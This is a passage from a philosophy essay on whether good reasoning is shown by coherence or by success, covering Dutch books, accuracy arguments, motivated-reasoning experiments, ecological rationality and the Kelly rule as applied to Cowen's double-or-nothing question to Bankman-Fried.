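Maria Lasonen-Aarnio explains this advantage in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways across many situations. On her view, a belief is reasonable if it comes from dispositions that tend to produce knowledge. Vicki has such dispositions but is in a place where they fail, while her neighbour would do badly anywhere. The view also gives the right verdict on the shipowner, since a tendency to dismiss worries that would be expensive to act on is a bad one even when the ship arrives. But we still have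 to say in which situations a good disposition should succeed, and Goldman's difficulty with normal worlds suggests that this won't be easy.

Amia Srinivasan questions whether we should trust our sympathy for Vicki. In *The Fragile Estate* (2013), she had already described our knowledge as "hostage to forces outside our control". In a later article, *Radical Externalism* (2020), she describes Radha, whose husband beats her. Radha believes she deserves the beatings because everyone around her says so and she has found nothing wrong with the idea on reflection. Like Vicki, she has responded sensibly to misleading evidence. But many people who are sure that Vicki's beliefs are justified hesitate to say the same of Radha's. Srinivasan concludes that justification depends on how a person's beliefs are actually connected to the truth, and that Vicki's case is a poor guide.

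Radha's case is a strong argument against treating justification as purely internal, but a weaker one for calling her irrational. We can say that a cruel ideology has left her with an unjustified belief without finding fault in her thinking, and it seems unfair to blame her reasoning for what her neighbours taught her. If so, Radha has made an error, as Vicki has.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

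Clifford tells his readers what the shipowner was thinking, but in real life we rarely know this. Psychologists who study *motivated reasoning*, in which people's wishes influence their conclusions, need a way to detect it that doesn't depend on who turns out to be wrong.

One way is to give people the same evidence and vary what they want it to show. Peter Ditto and David Lopez did this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Participants tested their saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they lacked a certain enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some participants were told that this meant they were healthy, and others were told it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished. About half of them tested the strip again in some way, compared with fewer than one in five of those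 who got the good news.

There is an innocent explanation for this, although it looks like the shipowner's habit of accepting a pleasant answer quickly. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency and the test is 90% accurate. Someone with a bad result has only a 32% chance of having the deficiency, while someone with a good result has a 99% chance of being healthy. It would be reasonable to check a bad result more carefully than a good one, whatever one hoped for.

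David Eil and Justin Rao dealt with this problem in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011) by comparing people's changes of opinion with those required by Bayes's rule. Participants estimated how they ranked for intelligence or attractiveness in a group of ten, then learned whether they ranked above or below another, randomly chosen member. Someone who first thought every rank equally likely should lower their estimated chance of being in the top half from 50% to 22% after hearing "below", or raise it to 78% after hearing "above".

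Participants followed Bayes's rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, their changes of opinion were much less predictable and didn't properly reflect the strength of the evidence. The difference disappeared in a control version where the ranks were random numbers that nobody cared about. The calculation allows for each person's prior beliefs, so surprise can't explain the difference as it might in the saliva test. Later experiments of this kind have had mixed results, so how large or general the effect is remains uncertain. But we can use the method to find a fault in someone's reasoning without first finding that their conclusion was false. For example, a participant who ignored bad news might really have been the most intelligent person in the group.

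### Slips and faulty competence

A single piece of bad reasoning is weak evidence about a person's general ability to reason. Brian Weatherson (2024), in a chapter called *Rationality*, gives the example of Coraline, who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if the date is right and loses the number of dollars written on a slip of paper if it is wrong. A few minutes ago she saw that the number was one billion, but she is somehow convinced that it was ten. She takes the bet and wins, because the date is right.

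If there is even a one in a million chance that the book is wrong, the bet costs her about $1,000 on average. Taking it was wildly irrational, but Weatherson doesn't think her belief about the battle was. He locates the fault by looking at what else she would do. She would also take $50 over the amount on the slip, and would make the same bet about other facts she had good evidence for. She would choose sensibly if the bet about Agincourt didn't involve the slip. So the fault is in her belief about the slip, and we can see this only from a pattern of choices.

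An exhausted shipowner who usually has his ships inspected might forget once, which would be a slip like the shopper's forgotten soap. But an owner who dismisses every warning that would cost him money has a faulty way of forming beliefs, which rest won't correct.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that experiments can't reveal a fault of this second kind in ordinary people's basic ability to reason. He borrowed the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. People who muddle a sentence when tired still know their language. Linguists work out its grammar from what native speakers accept as correct, so they could hardly discover that all native speakers have the wrong grammar. Cohen thought that standards of good reasoning likewise come from what ordinary people accept when they think carefully.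 If so, the same intuitions determine both how people should reason and how they are competent to reason, so the two can't differ. He attributed mistakes in experiments to distraction, misleading questions or a lack of training. On this view, the Harvard doctors and students who misjudged the test for a rare disease needed a lesson in statistics, but their capacity to reason was not at fault.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a serious difficulty for this approach in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number is more likely to come up if it hasn't for a long time, even after thinking it over. Stich and Nisbett quote a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught it. If good reasoning were whatever people endorse on reflection, the gambler's fallacy would be good reasoning for these people,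 but a fair die is no more likely to show a six after 20 throws without one.

Cohen could reply that these people would change their minds if someone explained probability to them properly. Many of them probably would, but this shows only that they can learn the right rule, not that they already know it. A more useful test is whether a mistake disappears when people have enough time, a clear question and a good reason to get it right. If it does, it was probably a slip. If people keep making the same mistake in the same direction, we have good evidence of a faulty habit, even if they could be trained out of it.

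### False beliefs that pay

The shipowner's belief was useful to him. It saved him the cost of an overhaul and let him watch the ship leave without worry, and he lost no money when it sank. If a belief were rational whenever it served the believer's goals, we might have to call his belief rational as far as his comfort and finances were concerned.

Broome describes a case with a much larger reward. A demon threatens to destroy the world unless you hold some contradictory beliefs. You have an excellent reason to acquire them, and if a pill would give them to you, you should take it. Deciding to take it would be rational, but Broome points out that you would then not be fully rational, because you would hold contradictory beliefs.

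In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), Thomas Kelly argues against the view that rational belief is a matter of achieving one's goals, including the goal of knowing the truth. Suppose you plan to see a film and don't want to know how it ends, but somebody tells you. Knowing the ending serves none of your goals and frustrates one of them. You still have a good reason to believe what you heard, because the evidence supports it whatever your goals are. It would be odd to defend disbelieving it by saying that you never wanted to know.

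Kelly doubts that everyone has a general goal of believing the truth about everything, though a defender of the goal-based view might say so. There are countless trivial facts that most people don't care about at all, yet evidence about those facts still gives them reasons for belief.

Clifford objects to comforting beliefs for a different reason, which is that they do harm in the long run. He compares believing without evidence to stealing from someone who never notices the loss. The victim may be no worse off, but the thief has become dishonest, and Clifford fears a society in which people lose the habit of testing what they hear. This argument is itself about consequences, so it is weaker against a false belief that would do more good than harm, while Kelly's argument applies to that belief too.

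The hardest cases are beliefs that help to make themselves true. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, Clifford's essay helped to provoke the philosopher William James's "The Will to Believe" twenty years later. James liked the example of a mountaineer who must leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if confident. Suppose the chance of success is 60% for a nervous climber and 80% for a confident one. A climber who knows this and becomes confident has evidence to support believing that the chance is 80%. But if the leap required complete certainty, the climber would have to believe more than the evidence supports. It might then be rational to try to become certain, but the certainty would still be unjustified, even if the climber landed safely.

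## A bettor who is certain to lose

Most of the agents so far could blame a loss on luck or on a fact they had no way of knowing. Now suppose a bettor thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. One ticket pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it stays dry. The bettor considers 60 cents a fair price for each and buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

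This is a *sure loss*, a set of choices that leaves the agent worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. The alternative here was to keep the money. Bad luck didn't cause the loss, because the bettor would have lost in any weather. Nor did an error about the weather, because the bettor could have predicted the loss from the two percentages alone. The remaining explanation is a fault in the bettor's reasoning. Although one patient's death can't prove anything about a surgeon, this loss does seem to prove that the bettor reasoned badly.

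### Dutch books and money pumps

A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s and used the word "coherent" for beliefs that don't expose their holder to such a loss.

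These are the beliefs that obey three laws of probability. No probability is below 0 or above 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Rain and no rain are incompatible and one of them must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If a person breaks any of these laws and will buy or sell tickets at prices that match their beliefs, a bookmaker can combine bets so that the person is certain to lose money. If the bettor had given rain and no rain 40% each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1.

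This would be a poor argument for obeying the laws if people who obeyed them could also be certain to lose. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that they can't be, at least with a finite number of bets of this kind. For example, someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 40% chance pays $1 for the two tickets and gets $1 back.

The *money pump* is a similar argument about preferences. It can be illustrated with the earlier example of the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Starting with juice, this person pays 10 cents to exchange it for coffee, 10 cents to exchange the coffee for tea, and 10 cents to exchange the tea for juice. They end up with juice again but are 30 cents poorer, and would be willing to repeat the trades.

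### The same argument for accuracy

People don't form beliefs mainly to win bets, so a betting loss doesn't obviously show that anything is wrong with the beliefs themselves. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) therefore evaluates beliefs by their accuracy instead of by money won or lost. An outright belief is either true or false, but degrees of confidence are judged by how close they are to the truth. The Brier score, for example, measures this distance by squared error. If it rains, the bettor's error is (1 − 0.6)² for rain plus (0 − 0.6)² for no rain, or 0.52.

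| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The bettor would be closer to the truth with 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the weather, and can know this without knowing anything about the weather. Joyce proved more generally that, on any measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions, any set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability has an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a modern version of the theorem, which adds that beliefs that obey the laws never have such an alternative.

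Joyce took the mathematics from a game that de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage designed. A miser receives a dollar for stating some probabilities, and later pays back part of it according to how inaccurate the probabilities were. In Joyce's example, a miser who gives a claim 0.6 and its opposite 0.2 pays back 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3, the miser would pay back 9 cents or 49 cents, a penny less in either case.

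The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. If we used plain distance instead of squared distance, the bettor's total error would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either weather. Switching to 0.5 and 0.5 would also give 1, so it would no longer be a sure improvement. Defenders of the argument reject plain distance because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely has an expected error of 0.48 from saying so, but only 0.40 from claiming to be certain of rain. Defenders therefore require a measure on which anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to be the most accurate. This is a sensible requirement for a forecasting contest, but a critic can complain that it favours coherent people from the start.

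Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different problem. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. You are 70% confident of heads and, incoherently, 60% confident of tails. The only coherent pairs that are certain to be more accurate put heads between about 53% and 57%, so you would have to give up the 70% that your evidence clearly supports. The natural correction is to keep heads at 70% and lower tails to 30%, even though this makes your beliefs less accurate if the coin lands tails. The accuracy argument shows that something is wrong with your beliefs, but not which of them to change.

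The argument also assumes that your beliefs don't affect the facts. Imagine a mind-reader who controls whether a claim is true. If your confidence is 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its opposite, the mind-reader makes the claim true, and your error is only 0.05. If you adopt any other beliefs, the mind-reader makes the claim false when your confidence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Every coherent pair then has an error of at least 0.50, so the incoherent pair does best. Joyce accepts that rationality permits the incoherent beliefs here, and restricts the accuracy argument to cases where believing a claim doesn't help make it true or false.

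### Is the loss the fault or only a symptom?

An obvious objection to the betting argument is that the bettor might never meet a clever bookmaker, or might refuse to gamble. Another is that the same prices could guarantee the bettor a gain, through what the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". A bookmaker who bought both rain tickets from the bettor at 60 cents each would pay $1.20 and collect only $1, so the bettor would be certain to gain 20 cents. This possibility seems to count in favor of incoherence if the possibility of a sure loss counts against it.

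Hájek points out in reply that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Someone who gives rain and no rain 50% each would also sell both tickets at 60 cents each, and would make the same 20 cents. But they wouldn't buy the tickets at that price, so a coherent bettor avoids the loss and can still make the gain.

It is harder to show that someone who would accept each bet separately should accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might stake $2 on either of two bets but refuse to make both, to avoid the risk of having to walk home. Philosophers usually deal with this by imagining very small bets or by measuring the payoffs in utility, so the argument relies on a theory of value as well as on beliefs.

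Some sure losses aren't signs of irrationality. Suppose that in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician was 90% confident that the theorem was true and so would have sold, for 90 cents, a ticket that paid $1 if it was. The theorem is true in every possible world, so the loss of 10 cents was certain. Anyone who can add 60 and 60 can foresee the rain bettor's loss, but nobody could have shown the mathematician the mistake without a proof. Since 90% was a reasonable level of confidence, the mathematician was in error but not irrational.

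Ramsey seems to have objected mainly to the bettor's inconsistency, rather than to the loss of money. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which he thought absurd. The two rain tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, because one of them must pay out, but the bettor will give $1.20 for them and only $1 for a dollar banknote. On this interpretation, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms defends, the Dutch book is a dramatic way of revealing that the bettor puts two values on the same thing, which is a fault whether or not a bookmaker exploits it.

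So the case that looked best for judging people by results supports the coherence view at least as well. The loss is good evidence of bad reasoning because neither luck nor error can explain it, but it isn't what makes the reasoning bad. A defender of the success view can reply that valuing the same thing in two ways would be a harmless quirk if it never led to a loss. We can test part of this reply by checking whether incoherent people do lose as a result.

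### The search for people who lost money

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the psychological literature for evidence that people are repeatedly exploited because of circular preferences. None of the 107 articles related to money pumps described a real person to whom this had happened.

They also examined preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In a classic pair of bets from 1971, one gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The two are worth almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people prefer to play the first, but ask for more money to sell the second.

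Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets but values it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader could sell them the riskier bet for $5, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3. The bettor would have lost $2 and would own neither bet.

Arkes and colleagues found that only four of 1,036 articles on the subject tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result. In those experiments, people soon learned to stop reversing them. In one, the rate of reversals began at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of exploitation, and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions.

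Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events together were more likely than one of them alone. An older experiment had found much the same with real money.

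This is much less evidence than one would expect for a claim that so many textbooks repeat. But as Arkes and colleagues admit, failing to find harm doesn't show that there is none, and hardly anyone had looked. Their four best studies can also support the view that incoherence is harmful. Participants stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds of losing money, which suggests they noticed that incoherence was costing them. Outside a laboratory, someone who pays slightly too much for both insurance and lottery tickets may never compare the two mistakes.

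Other people may be harmed, too. Arkes and colleagues themselves describe a study in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals read realistic rape cases with DNA evidence. When the files gave the reliability of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, but only 32% did when the files gave the same information as numbers of people out of 100,000. Ramsey called this dependence on form absurd, and in a real court it would harm the defendant.

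Some evidence suggests that coherence doesn't lead to accuracy. In one study, researchers asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes's rule, and whether they agreed with the medical evidence. The correlation between the two was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. A single study on one subject can't show how often this happens, but it gives no reason to expect that people who make their beliefs more consistent will thereby make them more accurate.

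Complete coherence is also out of reach. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each. Checking these 3,000 beliefs for conflicts between any two would mean comparing 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, this would take 156 eight-hour working days, not the "over six years" that Arkes and colleagues mistakenly give. Checking pairs would also miss some conflicts, because three beliefs or preferences can be inconsistent together even when every pair is consistent, as the drinker's circular preferences are. There are about 4.5 billion sets of three among 3,000 beliefs, and checking them at the same pace would take more than 400 years without a day off. Nobody could sensibly spend a life on this, so it must often be rational to leave some inconsistencies undiscovered.

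### Success in a particular environment

Arkes and colleagues propose judging reasoning by how well it serves people's goals in the conditions they face, an approach they call *ecological rationality*. A researcher starts with someone's goal and the strategies available for reaching it, describes the environment, and works out where each strategy outperforms the others. In *Why Heuristics Work*, Gigerenzer describes this as finding the environments in which a rule of thumb succeeds or fails.

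Suppose an investor must guess which of two plans will earn more and has three clues about each. A careful method gives the clues weights of 4, 2 and 1 and adds up the points. A quick rule called "take-the-best" uses only the most important clue on which the plans differ. With these weights the two methods always agree, because a plan that is ahead on the first clue has 4 points and its rival can get at most 3 from the others. With weights of 4, 3 and 2 they can disagree, because the second and third clues together outweigh the first.

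Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which 90% to 97% of comparisons met at least one of three conditions that make the two methods agree. The quick rule, take-the-best, can even be more accurate when the investor has to estimate the weights from only a few past cases, because the careful method then treats some coincidences in the data as real patterns. Yet take-the-best can produce circular preferences, so someone who judged it only by coherence would rate it poorly.

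Some apparent incoherence disappears when we know what a person is trying to do. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. The extra apple seems to change the guest's preference between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. But in both cases the guest is following the simple principle of not taking the last piece.

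A defender of coherence can accept this and describe the options more fully, as "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples". The guest's choices are then consistent. But the drinker with circular preferences could likewise say that tea in place of coffee is different from tea in place of juice. To accept the guest's excuse and reject the drinker's, we need a view about which differences between options are worth caring about, and the rules of coherence don't supply one.

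In some environments, coherence has practical benefits. Males of one African fish species watch their rivals fight, and can infer that if A beats B and B beats C, then A is stronger than C. A fish that couldn't make this inference might attack the strongest male in the group and get badly hurt. Arkes and colleagues consider coherence valuable in such cases because it helps the fish avoid injury.

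The weakness of this approach is that we learn only how a strategy does in environments that somebody has already studied. A person who faces a new environment has to decide which of the old ones it resembles, and they can't work that out from the strategy's past success.

### Coherent but absurd

Avoiding sure loss doesn't settle whether someone is rational, either. A person who is nearly sure of being Napoleon is safe from Dutch books if their probabilities obey all the laws of probability.

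Arkes and colleagues give a much more serious example. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment caused about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%. A bookmaker could take nine-tenths of a cent from this person with a pair of $1 tickets, but most of us would still much rather have them as health minister.

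In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) turn this into a general argument against choosing rules of rationality by how well they perform. Both are AI safety researchers who wanted to know how to act when deeply uncertain about the long-term future. They consider four possible meanings of "performing well" and conclude that none gives much guidance on what to believe.

The first is avoiding strategies that are certain to do worse than an alternative. They point out that the theorems show only that a person who avoids such strategies behaves *as if* they had precise probabilities. The theorems leave open which probabilities these are, and the person needn't actually have precise ones. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 70%, and allows any bet that isn't worse than not betting at every probability in this range. They might buy a ticket that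 pays $1 if it rains for 65 cents and later sell it for 45, since each deal looks good at one end of the range, and they would then be certain to lose 20 cents. They can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans, because buying at 65 and selling at 45 is worse than doing nothing, whatever the chance of rain.

Performing well could also mean doing well in the long run. Mathematicians have found methods that guarantee this for a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler tries all the machines and gradually favours the better ones, and can get an average payout as close as desired to that of the best machine. These guarantees require many attempts and visible results. Clifton and DiGiovanni care about questions such as whether a measure to control an advanced AI system will prevent a catastrophe, where people may get only one attempt and can't yet observe the outcome.

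Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that past success is a reason to trust a method only if the same causes are still at work. Many people judge character well by gut feeling, and we can see why they would have learned to, but this gives them no reason to pick shares that way. A belief about which causes will carry over needs its own justification, and if that is also past success, we have to ask again whether the same causes are still at work. Suppose it has rained for ten days. One person expects rain tomorrow because the weather has been wet. Another has believed all along that rain comes in runs of exactly ten days, and expects sunshine. Both have predicted every day correctly so far, so we can't use their records to decide whom to believe.

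The last meaning is agreement with our intuitions about how to behave. For example, some people reject imprecise probabilities because these can imply that we have no idea whether our attempts to do good will succeed. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we care about consequences, we can't reject a rule merely because we dislike what it recommends. This is the least convincing of their four replies, because an absurd recommendation is often a sign that a premise is false. People regularly test principles against cases this way in logic and ethics.

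### Principles that don't come from winning

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles accepted for reasons other than performance. Their main example is Occam's razor, which gives less weight to theories with more kinds of things in them or more complicated laws. It favours the person who expects more rain, because "the weather is wet" is simpler than "rain comes in runs of exactly ten days". Another is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to prefer one. Someone who combined Occam's razor with a rule for learning from evidence and then maximised expected utility could give "winning" a definite meaning, but only by accepting those principles first.

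They say we should accept such principles because our "philosophical conscience can't deny them". This sounds a lot like an intuition, so their disagreement with the people who reject imprecise probabilities may be about whether to trust intuitions about general principles or intuitions about particular decisions. They also recommend suspending judgment wherever the principles don't settle a question, and accept that people who want to help everyone equally may then have no idea what to do.

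One reader argued that even someone this uncertain can rule out some plans. For example, a donor might not know whether a cause does more good than harm, but be about to read a report that is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. Giving $2,000 after an encouraging report and nothing after a discouraging one costs the same on average as giving $1,000 regardless, and it seems clearly better. This is consistent with DiGiovanni and Clifton's position, which is only that the donor may be unable to compare reading the report with not reading it. Research has side effects, and the donor may not know whether they are good or bad. But if reading the report took five seconds and had no side effects, the donor would have a plan worth following without first deciding whether the cause was good.

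Other readers complained that nobody holds the view the essay attacks. One said they knew of no decision theorist or member of LessWrong who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell people what to do, and asked why the essay quoted so few opponents. The authors conceded that more citations would have helped, but said they often met people who tried to settle disputes by asking which beliefs or decision rules perform best, as if everyone already agreed on what that meant. Another reader objected that "winning" is a loose term that could include learning from evidence and taking advice. The authors replied that this looseness was the problem they were describing.

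The critics are probably right that hardly anyone would defend the view if it were stated explicitly. But Yudkowsky came close to it in 2008, when he promised to abandon his method if a rival systematically earned more. To keep that promise, he would first have to decide which problems to count, and whose probabilities to use when the results aren't known yet.

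## A favourable gamble repeated until ruin

Two people can agree on a game and its odds and still disagree about which way of playing it earns more. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put such a case to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total welfare, and said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

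Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths could never interact. Otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and gaining it now wouldn't double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds, but then accepted the "pure hypothetical". When Cowen suggested that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered "not necessarily", because it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never plainly said he would keep playing, but his neutrality about risk implies that he should.

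Each round multiplies the value of the world by 1.02 on average (0.51 × 2), so ten rounds multiply it by 1.22. But the player has to win all ten to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. About one player in 840 would end up with 1,024 Earths, and the rest would have nothing. Someone who never stops will last about two rounds on average.

Cowen compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payout is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A player who cared only about the average would pay any price to play, but someone who paid $1,000 would make a profit only one time in 512.

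### The Kelly rule

A player betting money, unlike one betting Earths, can stake only part of what they have. The Bell Labs researcher Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets early but unreliable news of baseball results and can still bet at even odds. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but Kelly thought this would be "little comfort", since a gambler who continued indefinitely would go broke with probability one.

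Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of their money in every round. After W wins and L losses they have (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L times what they started with. If they win each bet with probability p, then in the long run the logarithm of their money grows in each round by

G(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is greatest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. When the chance of winning is 51%, the Kelly rule is therefore to stake 2% each round.

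Here are the results of four policies for someone who starts with $100 and plays 1,000 rounds at Cowen's odds:

| Share staked each round | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $149 | $122 |
| 4% | $222 | $100 |
| 10% | $737 | $5 |
| 100% | About $40 billion | $0 |

Larger stakes raise the average result, but beyond 2% they lower the median, the result that half of players fall below. This happens because a win doesn't fully make up for a loss of the same percentage. A player who stakes 10%, wins once and loses once has 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the original money, and 510 wins against 490 losses aren't enough to offset this. *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1971) describes a critical stake above which a player's money almost surely shrinks to nothing, even though every bet is favourable. At these odds, the critical stake is about 4%.

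### Two meanings of winning in the long run

A policy can win in the long run by having the highest average result, or by almost surely ending up ahead of its rivals. At Cowen's odds, the all-in policy wins in the first sense and the Kelly rule in the second. After ten rounds, a Kelly player is ahead of an all-in player in 839 cases out of 840. But the all-in player's average result is 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22, times the starting money, which the Kelly player can match only by winning every round.

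Bankman-Fried openly chose the first meaning. According to *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a post written soon after FTX collapsed, he told Stanford students who planned to earn money for charity that the median amount they could give should very likely be zero or close to it. He also said that if they thought their plan had more than a 30% chance of reaching its target, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough.

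The high average comes from an unbroken winning streak, which has a small but real probability after any finite number of rounds and a prize large enough to pull up the average. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, attributes the high average to scenarios with zero probability, but a commenter pointed out that such scenarios add nothing to an average. If the game never ends, the streak has probability zero and the all-in player's expected result is nothing. So an all-in player can use the average to defend playing a million rounds, but not playing forever.

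Kelly recognised limits to his rule. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, he wrote, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. He also imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and won't let him reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest average return, because a loss doesn't reduce what he can bet later. The case for small stakes depends on winnings and losses being carried forward.

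A reliable gain can also take a very long time. At Cowen's odds, a Kelly player needs about 27,000 rounds, or 74 years at one round a day, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of where they started.

### If the value really doubles

Someone who accepts expected utility can't easily object to the all-in policy if each win really doubles everything the player cares about. Its defenders usually say that we can't picture such a prize. By the tenth round it has to be 1,024 times as good as the present world, if losing everything counts as zero, so our reluctance may only mean that we are imagining something much less valuable. But if we can't picture the prize, we also lack good grounds for being sure it is worth the risk.

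The condition is also very demanding. If losing everything counts as zero, a 51% chance is worth taking only if the prize is at least 1.96 times as valuable as what the player has now, so the second Earth must be worth at least 96% as much as the first. Bankman-Fried worried that people might have settled the second Earth anyway. If that possibility reduced its value by 5%, he would have to refuse the gamble.

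He thought charitable giving came close to meeting this condition. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he said that fighting a single tropical disease could use a billion dollars a year. He estimated that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. On this view, a charity can do as much with its second billion as with its first, whereas a millionaire gets little from a second million.

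Constantin replies that large donors soon use up their best opportunities. The first grant to an organisation usually does more good than the tenth, and the first person it hires matters more than the hundredth. A donor could probably buy twice as many mosquito nets with $2,000 as with $1,000, but not do twice as much good with $2 billion as with $1 billion. With a 51% chance of winning, even a modest decline in the good done by each extra dollar would make the all-in bet a bad one.

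Constantin also accuses Bankman-Fried of misunderstanding the Kelly rule. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he considered someone with $100,000 who has a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000, but he would have bet about $50,000, because he valued money almost in proportion to its amount. Constantin objects that the rule follows from repeated betting and doesn't assume any particular attitude to money. She is right about where the rule comes from, but he had specified a single bet, so the long-run argument didn't apply and his attitude to money did matter. Even if he repeated this bet, staking half his money each time wouldn't ruin him, because the rare wins are so large. Half his money is five times the Kelly stake here, and repeatedly staking five times the Kelly amount at Cowen's odds would ruin him.

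Another answer is that utility has an upper limit. Suppose nothing could be more than 1,000 times as good as the present world. A player with 512 times the present value would refuse the next round, since a 51% chance of 1,000 is worth only 510. But this player would already have accepted nine rounds, with a one in 428 chance of surviving them all. A limit on utility therefore prevents endless play but not almost certain ruin, unless the limit is low or value starts to level off early.

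Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why no answer is likely to satisfy everyone. They describe a chain of gambles that starts with a good outcome for certain. Each later gamble has 99.9% of the previous one's chance of success and a vastly larger prize. If every step is an improvement, and improvements add up, the last gamble is better than the certain outcome, even though after 10,000 steps its chance of success is about one in 22,000. They call theories with this implication "reckless". On a "timid" theory, some step in the chain is not an improvement, so it can be permissible to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that improvements add up, so that each gamble could be better than the one before it without the last being better than the certain outcome. Cowen's game makes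 recklessness look foolish, but someone who refuses to play it on principle may have to accept timidity.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson opposed the Kelly rule for decades. In an argument Thorp quotes at length, he accepted the mathematical result that, over a long enough period, the rule almost certainly leads to more wealth than any other. But he rejected as a "false corollary" the claim that the rule must therefore have the highest expected utility for everyone. The all-in player is a counterexample, since someone who values each dollar equally has a higher expected utility from staking everything, however many rounds there are.

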